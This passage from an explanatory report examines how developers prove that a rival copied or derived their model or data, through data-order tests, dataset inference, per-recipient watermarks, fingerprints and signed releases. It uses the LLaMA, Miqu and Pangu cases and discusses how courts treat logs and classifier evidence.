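Here μ(x) is the probability the suspect model assigns to example x, μ₀(x) is the probability from the reference model, and t is the example's position in the training order. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 if the two rankings match perfectly and averages 0 if they are unrelated. The table below uses invented data for five examples, with rank 5 for the one the suspect model seems to have memorized best.

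| Example | Position in training | Rank in the suspect model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 4 |

The correlation is 0.8. There are 120 ways to order five examples, and eight of them would match the model's ranking at least this well. If the developer shuffled the examples randomly and the model is independent, the chance of such a good match is 8 in 120, or 6.7%. This p-value is not the probability that the rival is innocent, which also depends on the other evidence.

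Five examples aren't enough for an accusation, but a developer can use millions. For a large number of examples, n, the p-value comes from:

t = ρ√[(n − 2) / (1 − ρ²)]

In this formula, t is a test statistic, not a position in training. With a correlation of 0.01, 10,000 examples give a t of 1 and a p-value of about 16%, which is unremarkable. A million examples give a t of 10 and a p-value below 10⁻²³. Kuditipudi and colleagues typically found correlations between 0.001 and 0.1, which are too weak to notice in a few examples but give very strong evidence over many.

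### What the test detected

Kuditipudi and colleagues used two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo, whose training order is largely public. The suspect models were mostly versions that other people had fine-tuned.

| Suspect models | Result |
|---|---|
| 29 fine-tuned Pythia models | p-value of 10⁻⁸ or less for 25 of them |
| 12 fine-tuned OLMo models | Below 10⁻⁴ for all, and below 10⁻¹³ for nine |
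| An OLMo model after another 544 billion tokens of training | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| An OLMo-1.7 model after another 2.3 trillion tokens | Below 10⁻⁴ |
| Unrelated models, including Llama 3 8B, compared with Pythia's training order | Above 0.1 for all |

The four Pythia models with weaker results were all the smallest size in that test, 1.4 billion weights. Three of them had become much worse at predicting Pythia's training text. Kuditipudi and colleagues conclude that these models escaped detection only by losing quality. This conclusion may be too optimistic for the developer, because a model can get worse at predicting general web text and still be useful for a specialised task such as finance.

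The test also appears to have exposed a mislabeled public model. According to its documentation, pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on a version of the dataset without duplicates. The test found no significant match between the model's memory and the order of that version, but it did find a match with the order of the original dataset, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰. Other researchers had been using the model to study how models learn.

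The evidence covers only models with at most 12 billion weights and rivals who start from the developer's weights. Kuditipudi and colleagues did not test models distilled from another model's answers, so the result may not apply to the campaigns against Claude.

### How much text does the test need?

If the rival's API reveals token probabilities, the developer can send it extracts from the training data and record their probabilities. Kuditipudi and colleagues used 100,000 extracts of 64 tokens each, or 6.4 million tokens, for the fine-tuned Pythia models, and generally a million or more extracts for OLMo. They estimate that 64 million tokens are usually enough for a p-value below 0.001, which would cost about $179 at OpenAI's May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini.

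Many APIs return only text, but the developer can still send the beginning of an extract and check whether the model continues it with the right token. With three million extracts and one attempt at each, this test gave a p-value of 0.00016 for an OLMo model.

Both methods require the developer to send its training data to the company it suspects. The developer can avoid revealing secrets by sending only public texts, such as Wikipedia articles. The company could still notice millions of strange requests and block the account, so the developer may need a court or an expert both sides accept to obtain access.

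If the developer has only text that the rival's model wrote, it can look for phrases that match its training data and check whether more of them come from late in the training run. This test needed a lot of text. Even for an unmodified Pythia model, the median p-value was 30% with 640,000 tokens and 2.5% with 1.28 million. The test might help estimate how much of a website comes from a particular model, but it is useless for a single social media post.

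In a more sensitive method, the developer repeats the final phase of training with the data in a different random order, then compares the resulting copies with the original model. If the suspicion is right, the original should assign the suspect text a higher probability than the copies do. For very small models that write children's stories, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001. For a 7-billion-weight OLMo model, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave values above 0.06.

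This method needs less text but more computing. Repeating the last 1% of a $78 million training run would cost about $780,000 for each copy. In the experiments with small models, the method also stopped working well once the rival had fine-tuned the stolen model on about 1% as many documents as it was originally trained on.

### Why the order must be random and on record

The p-value is valid only if the developer shuffled its training data. Suppose the developer trained on web pages first and textbooks last. Textbooks may be easier for any good model to predict, so a rival's independently trained model could do better on the later examples and seem to be derived from the developer's. Developers often divide training into phases like this, but the test still works within any phase where the developer shuffled the data.

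A dishonest developer could also invent the training order. It could use an innocent rival's model to score a million documents, sort them by score, and claim to have trained on them in that order. The test would then show an almost perfect correlation. Requiring the order to come from a random seed wouldn't prevent this kind of fraud, because the developer could try a million seeds after seeing the rival's model and keep the one with the lowest p-value, which it could expect to be about one in a million by chance.

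An honest developer may have lost the training record. Kuditipudi and colleagues did not have the order for the second pass through the OLMo-1.7 data, so they had to use the order of the first pass, which the models had memorized less well. To compensate, they used five million extracts instead of one million.

Storing the order of the training data takes little space compared with storing hundreds of checkpoints. The seed, the dataset's hash and the exact version of the shuffling program may be enough to reconstruct it. If the program might not run in ten years, the developer can store the full list, which takes 8 gigabytes for a billion positions at eight bytes each.

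### What a date adds

When a developer makes a training record, it can publish a commitment, usually a hash of the record and some random data, to guard against claims that it invented the record later. Independent witnesses, like those that sign the roots of tamper-evident logs, can confirm the date.

| When the developer commits | What it commits to | What it can later show |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Dataset, seed, shuffling program and settings | It did not choose the order to match a rival's model |
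| During training | Each new checkpoint and batch of generated data | It had the unfinished model on those dates |
| Before release | Final weights | It had the finished model before anyone could copy the public version |

If the training records are undated, a thief who steals the whole archive can produce the same proof as the owner. If the owner committed to each checkpoint on the day they saved it, the thief's earliest commitment to that checkpoint will normally be later. The thief could claim to have trained the same model earlier and kept quiet, but would then have to explain how the owner was able to commit to hundreds of intermediate checkpoints.

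A record that appears only after a dispute has begun is easier to dismiss, even if it is true. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports that ten outside specialists reviewed the teams' technical reports and training logs in the South Korean competition. The government disqualified Naver Cloud for failing to train its model from newly initialised weights. Naver had used weights from an encoder in Alibaba's Qwen model, a component that converts images or sound into numbers. Asia Business Daily reports that the government did not consider Naver's explanation that it had its own encoder, because the evaluation had already started when Naver submitted it.

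The government was applying a procedural deadline, not accusing Naver of inventing evidence. But the case shows why a developer should assemble its records before it faces an accusation.

A commitment proves that a record existed by a certain date, but it doesn't prove that the record is accurate. A developer could commit to a data order it never used, but the data-order test should then find no correlation with its own model. It could also commit to thousands of orders and later reveal the one that happened to match a rival's model. A public log that numbers each developer's entries would expose this, because the verifier could ask why one training run needed thousands of commitments.

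Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that the developer disclose only part of the order of its training data to an outside examiner, such as the relative order of the Wikipedia articles. If the developer has put the order in a Merkle tree and published the root, it can prove the positions of those articles without showing the rest of its data.

### Did a rival train on a private dataset?

A thief may steal the training data but not the weights. The data-order test doesn't help if the thief then trains a new model on the data in a different order. The owner's records can show when it created or bought the dataset, which accounts read it, and how many bytes left its systems. A commitment can show that the owner had the data before the rival released its model, but neither the commitment nor the records show what the rival did with the data.

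The rival's own training log might show it, but the owner would need access to that log and a reason to trust it.

Dataset inference looks for evidence of theft in the suspect model. In the original version, *Dataset Inference* (2021), the owner compares the model's behavior on private training examples with its behavior on similar examples that nobody used for training. For image models, this detected theft with more than 99% confidence using as few as 50 private examples. Determining whether a model trained on one particular example is much harder. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) cites a finding that the accuracy of such tests falls to the level of guessing as the training dataset grows.

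A whole dataset gives a clearer answer than a small sample of texts. Suppose the model's average prediction error is 2.10 on the owner's private texts and 2.13 on similar texts not used in training, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group. With 100 independent texts in each group, a difference this large would arise by chance about 34% of the time, but with 10,000 in each, it would arise only about once in 90,000 trials.

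The comparison is fair only if the two groups are alike. If the private training texts are from 2023 and the unused ones are from 2026, any model from 2025 will probably do better on the older group. The owner should therefore divide the dataset randomly before using it, commit to the division, and keep the unused part private. Kuditipudi and colleagues point out that a rival that obtains the unused part can train on that too and remove the difference.

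Access records also matter here because they can help show that nobody copied the unused part into a training job or sent it to a supplier. Dataset inference may therefore depend on the owner's log even though it tests someone else's model.

| Question | Training and access records | Test of the suspect model |
|---|---|---|
| Did the owner have the dataset first? | Yes, with a dated commitment | Not tested |
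| Who could have copied it? | Accounts that read it, if the log is complete | Not tested |
| Did the rival train on it? | Only with the rival's own reliable records | Dataset inference can give statistical evidence |
| Did the rival start from the owner's weights? | Proof-of-learning can support the owner's claim to have trained them | The data-order test can link them to the rival's model |

Many owners never set aside an unused group of data. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) uses artificial data in such cases, and *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (2026) aims to work without the unused group.

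Access to the suspect model is another obstacle. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) relies on a trusted third party, such as a law enforcement agency, to run the test with more access than an ordinary customer gets. The third party can usually see token probabilities but not the weights. Newer methods need less access. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) uses only the tokens that a model produces, but it fine-tunes the model to test what it has memorized. Some APIs allow fine-tuning, but the method works only if the rival's does.

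*Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* also works from a model's outputs, but can fail if the rival used less than half of the owner's examples. This is a serious problem for a company that sells expert-written training data, because a thief might want only the best tenth of the collection and could stay below the threshold without trying to avoid detection. If the owner's log records which files the thief copied, the owner can limit the test to those files.

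## Can a leaked copy be traced to whoever received it?

In February 2023, Meta announced that it would give researchers access to the weights of its language model LLaMA "on a case-by-case basis" under a noncommercial licence. According to The New York Times (2023), 4,000 researchers outside the company received the model, and Meta soon had more than 100,000 requests. The Verge Today reports that on 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests, a torrent of the model appeared on the message board 4chan. People who download a torrent pass pieces of the files to one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down.

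Meta knew whom it had approved and emailed them their download links. Recipients paste the link into a blank line in Meta's download script, and the leaker seems to have forgotten to remove it before sharing the files. Shawn Presser, a developer who posts as shawwn, found a working link among the torrent's files and publicized it. Meta disabled the link within two hours.

Presser guessed that the link was unique to the leaker and that Meta could find the name by checking its list. Meta declined to discuss where the leak came from, telling Vice only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" (*Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*). Nellis reports in *Meta will keep releasing AI tools despite leak claims* that Meta also said it would keep releasing models to approved researchers.

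Closing the link did little to contain the leak. Presser copied the files to another host in about 90 minutes and updated his download script. On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about the script. GitHub applied the notice to 403 repositories but had no control over the torrent. In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (U.S. Senate, 2023) asked Meta how many researchers it had approved and how it had tracked the model's distribution. No reply from Meta appears to be public.

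Mistral had a much shorter list of recipients. Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that the chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. He described the file as "quantised (and watermarked)". Quantisation stores weights at lower precision to make the file smaller.

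Mensch did not say whether Mistral had identified the customer through the watermark or some other way. He asked the leaker to credit Mistral, commenting "Might consider attribution" on the Hugging Face page, and did not demand the model's removal.

### Why identical copies leave only suspects

If every recipient gets the same file, the leaked file has the same hash as all of their copies. The Verge Today reports that a researcher compared the leaked LLaMA with the official version and found that they matched. Presser found the same when he downloaded the files from Meta's server and opened the torrent. His torrent software checked the files and immediately began sharing them, without downloading anything more.

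A download log can narrow the list of suspects. Meta could exclude anyone who first downloaded the files after 3 March, and anyone who had downloaded only some of the four model sizes in the torrent. But if 1,000 people had downloaded all four by then, Meta could not tell from the log which of them leaked the files.

The link in the torrent was a lucky exception, and even that would identify only the person Meta had sent it to. That person could have forwarded the email, or someone could have broken into their account. After Presser publicised the link, the log would have filled with downloads by strangers, so the earliest entries would be the most useful.

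If the developer in the hypothetical theft described earlier had marked partner P-31's copy, it could have told that copy apart from the one research-0417 took.

### How to mark each copy

Researchers disagree about what to call a watermark that varies from copy to copy to identify each recipient. *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (Lederer, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) calls it a "fingerprint" and uses "watermark" for a mark that identifies the owner. Others use "fingerprint" for a trait that the model already has, so "recipient mark" is a clearer name.

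Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, put recipient marks in mixture-of-experts models, where a router picks the groups of weights, called experts, that process each token. The mark changes the router's choice when a prompt begins with a secret trigger, such as a made-up word. The developer prepares the copies as follows:

1. It gives each recipient a codeword, such as 16 symbols with four possible values each.
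2. It trains a small adjustment to the weights for every value at every position, 64 in all. Each adjustment steers the router to a particular expert when the prompt contains the trigger for that position.
3. For each recipient, it picks the 16 adjustments that spell the codeword and adds them to the original weights.

Marked weights = original weights + a₁ + a₂ + … + a₁₆

Here aᵢ is the adjustment for the symbol at position i. The developer trains the adjustments only once. This took Liu and colleagues one to two hours on a single GPU for two fairly small models. On a desktop computer, making a new copy then took 0.6 seconds for one model and 3.2 seconds for the other. Sixteen positions with four possible values each allow about 4.3 billion codewords.

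Six positions would give 4,096 codewords, just enough for LLaMA's 4,000 researchers. But almost every codeword would then belong to someone, so misreading one symbol would usually point to an innocent person. The extra positions allow some symbols to be misread without identifying the wrong person.

The marks can also make the model worse. Marked copies kept 96.9% of the original models' accuracy on average across four kinds of test, which Liu and colleagues call a negligible loss. Some drops were larger. For example, one model's score on a reading test fell from 45.7% to 38.3%, which a paying customer might well notice.

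### How to read the mark and find the recipient

If the developer can get the leaked weights, it can subtract the original weights and calculate how much of each adjustment remains. In an unaltered copy, the amounts were above 0.9998 for adjustments in the codeword and about 0.0001 for the rest. The developer can also run the model with each trigger and see which expert the router chooses. Both methods recovered every codeword in tests with up to 10,000 recipients.

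If a suspect offers the model only through an API, the developer can't inspect the weights but can still send the triggers and collect the answers. The developer then builds candidate copies with different symbols and keeps the symbols that best predict those answers. This recovered 234 of 240 codewords in full with 128 prompts per copy, and 239 with 256 prompts when the API also gave token probabilities.

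Lederer and colleagues say access to a suspect's weights is often unrealistic, whereas Liu and colleagues expect to get them through court orders or by buying a copy on the grey market. A developer can easily get the weights of a model like Miqu, which anyone could download. If a rival runs a stolen model on its own servers, the developer may have only the model's answers until a court orders disclosure.

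A host can also block strange triggers. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, avoid this problem by training the model to give plausible but unusual answers to secret questions in ordinary English. A marked model might answer "quince" when asked which fruit to put in a winter pie. They planted 24,576 such questions in a model with 8 billion weights without a significant loss of quality. The developer needs many questions because using one as evidence may reveal it, and other hosts can then block it.

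The mark, whether a codeword or a set of questions, doesn't name the recipient, so the developer has to look it up in its distribution record. This is a transfer record that also lists the mark and the account that prepared the copy. If the developer adds this record to a tamper-evident log before delivery, it cannot reassign the codeword to a different customer after a leak.

The tools for making the marks need an audit log too. An employee with access to the 64 adjustments, the original weights and the list of codewords could build any customer's copy in seconds and leak it, and the marks would point to that customer. A log of who used the tools would help the customer defend itself.

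A correct match identifies the organisation that received the copy. In the Miqu case, a recipient mark could at best have led Mistral to the customer. Mistral would have needed the customer's access records to find the employee who leaked the file, or to learn that an outsider had stolen it.

### What two recipients can do together

Two recipients who compare their copies can find where they differ and try to blur the mark. Suppose a developer gives four partners these codewords:

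| Partner | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Matches with the mixed reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-31 | A | C | B | D | A | B | 5 |
| P-44 | A | D | B | A | C | B | 4 |
| P-52 | C | C | B | D | C | A | 4 |
| P-67 | B | A | D | D | A | B | 2 |
| **Mixed reading** | A | C | B | D | C | B | |

If P-44 leaks its copy alone, the developer reads ADBACB and finds an exact match. If P-31 and P-44 instead run their copies side by side and choose which one answers each prompt, the developer might get the mixed reading in the last row, with positions 2 and 4 from P-31 and position 5 from P-44. P-31 is still the closest match, but P-52, which leaked nothing, now matches as well as P-44 does.

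Averaging the two sets of weights leaves more evidence. The adjustments for A, B and B at positions 1, 3 and 6 remain at full strength because both partners have them. At position 2, the developer finds half of C and half of D, and positions 4 and 5 are split the same way. Among these four partners, only P-31 and P-44 both have A at position 1, so they are the only pair that fits.

With more partners, the developer may be unable to tell which pair of partners was responsible. Four different pairs of codewords could produce exactly this average, including ACBAAB with ADBDCB, and the developer might have issued more than one of those pairs.

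Liu and colleagues choose codewords with a Tardos code, a randomised method designed to make groups of colluders traceable. Many recipients share a symbol at any given position, so colluders usually have some marks in common that they cannot find by comparing copies. The table shows the largest group in which the method identified every colluder in every trial after the group averaged the weights of their copies.

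| Codeword | 100 recipients | 1,000 recipients | 10,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 positions, 4 symbols | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 16 positions, 4 symbols | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| 12 positions, 16 symbols | 64 | 50 | 20 |

Liu and colleagues also report identifying at least one member of colluding groups as large as 100. That test included only 100 recipients, so when all of them colluded, any accusation would have been correct. The results for 10,000 recipients are more informative, because they show that a short codeword can fail against as few as two colluders.

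Secret questions need a different defence because, if each question is in only one copy, three colluders can query all three of their copies and discard any answer that differs from the other two. Nasery and colleagues therefore put each question in each copy with a probability of 24.3%. Any three copies then share about 1.4% of the questions, or about 29 of 2,048, and all three give the same marked answers to those. Another recipient's copy would contain only about seven of those 29, so the colluders should stand out.

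In simulated attacks by three colluders among 2,048 recipients, this method almost always identified at least one colluder with more than 2,048 questions. Larger groups are much harder to catch. For K colluders, the number of questions that Nasery and colleagues can prove sufficient grows in proportion to 2ᴷKᴷ⁺¹, so adding a fourth colluder multiplies it by about 25. They expect groups to stay small because running K models costs K times as much. But colluders who average their weights run only one model, so that reasoning doesn't apply to the attack that Liu and colleagues tested.

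### Do the marks survive changes?

A leaker may change the weights to remove the mark, or just to make the model more useful. The table shows how much of each mark survived.

| Change | Mark | What survived |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning for 300 steps | Liu and colleagues' codewords | At least 98% of symbols, read from the router; all, read from answers |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public set of instructions | 1,024 of Nasery and colleagues' secret questions | 77% of questions |
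| The same fine-tuning | 8,192 secret questions | More than 60% of questions |
| Quantising the marked weights to 4 bits | Liu and colleagues' codewords | All symbols, read from weights; at least 84.4%, read from answers |
| Removing the least-used quarter of experts in the marked layers | Liu and colleagues' codewords | All symbols, read from weights; 69% to 77%, read from the router |
| Averaging up to five copies, with 10,000 recipients | Liu and colleagues' codewords | Enough to identify every colluder from the weights |

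In their fine-tuning test, Liu and colleagues trained the model on only 600 examples, two per step. A company adapting a stolen model to its own business might use far more. Nasery and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning can erase a substantial share of planted answers even when nobody is trying to remove them.

Losing some questions matters less when the developer has many. Nasery and colleagues give an upper limit on the chance that an unmarked model will appear to be marked:

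False-positive rate ≤ exp[−(2/M)(m − M/k)²]

The developer tests M questions and requires the model to match on more than m of them. It chose each answer at random from k unusual candidates (3 in the main experiments). Suppose fine-tuning may have erased 40% of the questions, so the developer requires matches on just over half. The chance of a false positive is then at most about 0.4% with 100 questions, and less than one in four billion with 400. These limits assume that the developer has kept its random choices secret.

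A codeword can still identify a copy's recipient when some symbols are missing. With a quarter of the experts removed, the router reading still identified at least 90% of copies among 10,000 recipients. With half removed, it identified between 12% and 73%, depending on the model. Reading the weights worked every time because the adjustments were still in them.

Quantisation damages the model before it destroys this mark. Reading the mark from the weights still recovered every codeword at 3 bits with all three quantisation methods tested, and at 2 bits with two of them, though the models were unusable by 2 bits. These results are reassuring for a case like Miqu, but Mistral has not described its own watermark, so they don't show how well it worked.

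Merging is harder to assess because a leaker can merge a model with many different things. Liu and colleagues tested collusion by averaging differently marked copies of the same model. If the leaker instead averages a marked copy equally with an unmarked model of the same design, every adjustment should fall to about half strength. Half strength is the usual cut-off in Liu and colleagues' weight reading, so the developer might have to lower the cut-off. It is still far above the 0.0001 found for absent symbols, but differences between the two models could make the reading less clear. Nasery and colleagues also treat merging as a threat to their secret questions.

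A test against today's attacks can't establish that an identifying mark will still be readable in five years, because attackers will improve. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) cites MEraser, a method that researchers designed specifically to erase such marks.

### Fingerprints and the Pangu dispute

A model fingerprint is a measurable trait that a copy shares with the original, such as a pattern in its weights. Training leaves this trait behind, as in the data-order test described earlier, so the developer doesn't need to plant anything before release. But all 4,000 recipients of LLaMA would have had copies with the same fingerprint. It could help show that a suspect model descended from LLaMA, but not which researcher leaked the weights.

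Even showing that one model was derived from another can be hard. In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed on GitHub that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group examined the attention weights, which a model uses to relate the words in a text to one another. It measured how widely these weights were spread in each layer, then compared how the spread rose and fell from the first layer to the last in the two models. The patterns had an average correlation of 0.927, which HonestAGI considered too high for independent models. Critics also pointed to Alibaba copyright notices in the code that Huawei had published with Pangu.

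Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation. It said it had developed and trained Pangu on Huawei's own Ascend chips and had not continued training another company's model. It acknowledged using some open-source code and said it had kept the copyright notices because the licences required them. The notices are consistent with both accounts, since a company can reuse the code that runs a model without reusing the model's weights.

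The Pangu team disputed the fingerprint method in a reply on GitHub. They applied HonestAGI's calculation to other pairs of models and got 0.87 for an older Qwen model and Baichuan2-13B, a model from another Chinese company, and 0.84 for Baichuan2-13B and Pangu. If models from different companies routinely score this high, 0.927 is weaker evidence than it first appears.

The objection is serious. HonestAGI's method reduces millions of weights in each layer to a few numbers. If the spread of the weights tends to increase steadily through the layers of many models, those models' patterns will be strongly correlated even if nobody copied anything. The accusation against Upstage in Seoul had a similar flaw.

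However, 0.927 is higher than the scores the Pangu team offered in reply, and a handful of comparisons can't show how often independent models reach it. A fair test would calculate the score for many pairs of models known to be independent, and for pairs in which one model is known to descend from the other. Huawei could also have answered with dated checkpoints from early in Pangu's training. No independent examination appears to have settled the dispute.

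Alibaba's download records would not have helped much either, because it had released Qwen2.5-14B publicly under a licence that allowed others to modify and reuse it. Having a copy was therefore no sign of theft. The dispute was about whether Huawei had described its model's origin honestly.

### What a signed release can show

Some developers now sign the models they release so that users can detect a counterfeit or altered file. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025. It works with Sigstore, a free public signing service, as follows:

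1. The software hashes every file in the model and lists the hashes in a single document.
2. The publisher logs in to Sigstore with an existing account, such as a company email address. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that links this identity to a temporary signing key.
3. The software signs the list of hashes with the temporary key.
4. Sigstore adds an entry for the signature to a public Merkle-tree log.
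5. A user hashes the downloaded files, compares the results with the signed list, and checks that the signature belongs to the expected publisher.

The user has to check the publisher's identity as well as the signature. "Miqu Dev" could have signed the leaked model with a personal account, and the valid signature would have proved only that the account's owner had signed those files.

If Meta had signed LLaMA this way, all 4,000 recipients would have received the same valid signature. Anyone who downloaded the torrent could have used that signature to confirm that the leaked files were genuine. The public log would have contained the time of signing and Meta's identity, but nothing about downloads, because nobody has to notify Sigstore when they copy a file.

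A developer could sign each recipient's marked copy separately. An unaltered leak would then match one signature, which the distribution record would link to a recipient. Quantising the file or changing a single weight would break the match, so the developer would still need the mark inside the weights to trace altered copies. The developer might also prefer to sign with its own key and keep the signatures in a private log, because a public log could reveal how many copies it had distributed.

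Each partner can also sign a receipt containing the hash of its copy, which makes it hard for the partner to claim later that it received a different one. The receipt is most useful if the partner checks the hash on delivery, before anyone has a reason to dispute it.

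## Will a court accept the records, and what do they leave unproved?

After tracing a leak, a developer may want compensation or a court order that stops the recipient from using the material. In the United States, it would usually sue for misappropriation of a trade secret. Its logs can show that a file left and which account took it, but they rarely show what a rival company knew about the file or did with it. xAI's suit against OpenAI failed on those points.

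### What the owner has to prove

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets trade secret owners sue in federal court. Under the definitions in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, almost any technical or business information can be a trade secret. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret, and the information must be valuable because others don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. Weights, training data and a list of failed experiments could all qualify.

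The owner must then show misappropriation, which means acquiring, disclosing or using the secret. Acquiring it counts only if the defendant knew, or had reason to know, that someone had obtained it by improper means. Similarly, a company that uses a secret it got from someone else misappropriates it only if the company knew, or had reason to know, that something was wrong. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, spying, and breaking a duty of secrecy or persuading someone else to break one. Reverse engineering and independent discovery are lawful.

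| What the owner must show | What its records can contribute | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable secrecy measures | Access limits, refused requests, reviews of the log | Whether these were enough |
| Value from secrecy | Cost of the experiments behind the secret | Whether rivals already knew it |
| Acquisition, disclosure or use | Copying, with time and destination | What happened after the file left |
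| Knowledge | Confidentiality labels, signed agreements | What another company's staff understood |

xAI's amended complaint shows how an owner might argue that its measures were reasonable. According to Beck Reed Riden, a law firm that followed the case, xAI said it restricted Grok's code to a small group, required multi-factor logins for cloud storage, monitored unusual downloads and made departing employees certify that they had returned everything. Logs can support such claims or undermine them. If a policy limits a file to 20 people and the log shows 300 readers, the defendant will want the jury to see the log.

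An unread log can also leave the owner less time to sue. The deadline is three years after the owner discovered the misappropriation, or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. Google found Linwei Ding's early uploads in late December 2023, so a deadline counted from then would fall in late December 2026. But its systems had recorded the first upload on 21 May 2022. If a judge decided that a diligent company would have noticed the upload that day, the deadline would have passed in May 2025.

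Training records can help set the amount of compensation. A court can award the owner's losses plus any further benefit to the defendant, or a reasonable royalty instead. Suppose a stolen list of failed experiments saved a rival $10 million in computing. The court could award that amount and, if the theft was wilful and malicious, up to $20 million more. The law also applies to conduct abroad if someone committed an act in the United States that furthered the offence. A record of a download from a server in Oregon could establish such an act.

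The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 has a similar definition, which requires reasonable steps to keep the information secret. It expressly treats unauthorised copying of electronic files that contain the secret as unlawful acquisition, so an access log is directly relevant. A company that gets the secret from someone else is liable if it knew, or should have known, that the source was disclosing it unlawfully. Each country sets its own deadline for suing, up to six years.

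### How a log becomes evidence

An American court can exclude a log as hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that it is true. Courts often hold that an entry a computer generates automatically isn't hearsay, because no person made a statement. An engineer's written reason for approving a transfer is a person's statement, so it needs an exception to the hearsay rule.

The usual hearsay exception is for business records. According to Open Casebook's *803(6) and 902(10)*, someone with knowledge must have made or supplied the record at about the time of the event, and the company must have kept it in the course of its regular business and made such records as a regular practice. The other side can still keep the record out by showing that its source or preparation makes it untrustworthy. Routine logs fit these conditions better than a report that the company's lawyers requested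 after the theft.

Rule 803(7), reproduced in Crushendo's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, also allows a party to use the absence of an entry as evidence that something didn't happen, provided the company regularly recorded such events. A developer could use the rule to argue that nobody approved a copy, but the argument would fail if approvals were often missing from the log.

The party offering a log must also show that it is authentic, meaning that it is what the party says it is. This used to require a witness in court, even though the other side often didn't dispute the point. Since December 2017, Rule 902(13) has allowed a qualified person to certify in writing that a system produced the record and that the system gives accurate results. Joseph, in *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence*, advises the certifier to give their qualifications and explain how they obtained the record, as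 a witness would, instead of just asserting that the record is accurate. The other side must receive the record and the certification in advance. Joseph also suggests combining this certification with a business-records certification, which can deal with hearsay.

According to LexBlog, someone certifying a computer's record that a USB drive was connected, for example, would have to describe how the operating system makes such records and why they are accurate. A developer therefore needs an employee who understands the logging software well enough to do this, possibly years after the event.

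Rule 902(14) applies to copies of data, such as a forensic image of a laptop. A qualified person certifies that the copy and the original have the same hash. The committee notes in the U.S. Courts' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* stress that neither certification proves that the contents are true. For example, Google could truthfully have certified that its door system recorded a scan of Ding's badge in California on 6 December 2023, although Ding was in China.

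The table below applies these rules to the invented theft by account research-0417.

| Evidence | How to introduce it | What the defendant can still argue |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the checkpoint copy | Rule 902(13) certification | Someone else used the account |
| Disk image of workstation ws-212 | Rule 902(14) certification | Someone else put the file there |
| Written reason for sending a copy to partner P-31 | Business-records certification | The reason was false |
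| No approval for the copy to ws-212 | Rule 803(7) | Staff often skipped the approval system |

A matching hash shows only that the copy is identical to the original at the time of copying. If an administrator edited a log in March and an investigator copied it in June, the hashes would still match. A root hash that an outside witness signed in February could expose the edit. The evidence rules don't require this protection, because the judge asks only whether a reasonable juror could find the record genuine. But the jury makes the final decision about whether it is genuine, and a root hash held by an outsider gives jurors a better reason to trust the log than an employee's assurance does.

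The developer should also document the chain of custody, a record of who held each piece of evidence, when, and what they did with it. For a workstation, the record starts with whoever seized it and includes the drive's serial number, the hash of the disk image and every later transfer. If a day is missing from the record, the image may still be admissible, but the defendant can blame someone else for what is on it.

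### Would a classifier's verdict count?

A log entry records an event, such as a request from a particular account. When a classifier labels 500 accounts as distillers, the labels are conclusions about what the events mean. Courts normally expect such conclusions from an expert witness.

If an expert relies on the classifier, Rule 702 already applies. The judge must find it more likely than not that the expert's opinion rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, and that the expert applied those methods reliably to the case. The rule doesn't clearly cover classifier output that a developer presents without an expert, perhaps through an employee who ran the software but doesn't know how it works.

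Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the same tests to the output itself. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant because existing rules on expert testimony already handle complex computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). On 7 May 2026 the committee revised the draft but decided not to advance it, and planned to consult technology experts in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

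The revised draft in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional cases, other proof could be enough, such as convincing tests showing a low error rate. A Rule 902(13) certification alone would not be enough because it doesn't establish reliability.

The draft isn't law, but its explanatory note is a useful guide to what a defendant might attack. One question in the note is whether anyone has validated the system in conditions like those of the case. Khilar's group detectors, for example, worked well only when distillers were a far larger share of the accounts than they would be on a large service. One version also flagged most honest groups that were testing the model, so a company accused of distillation could argue that it was testing the model too.

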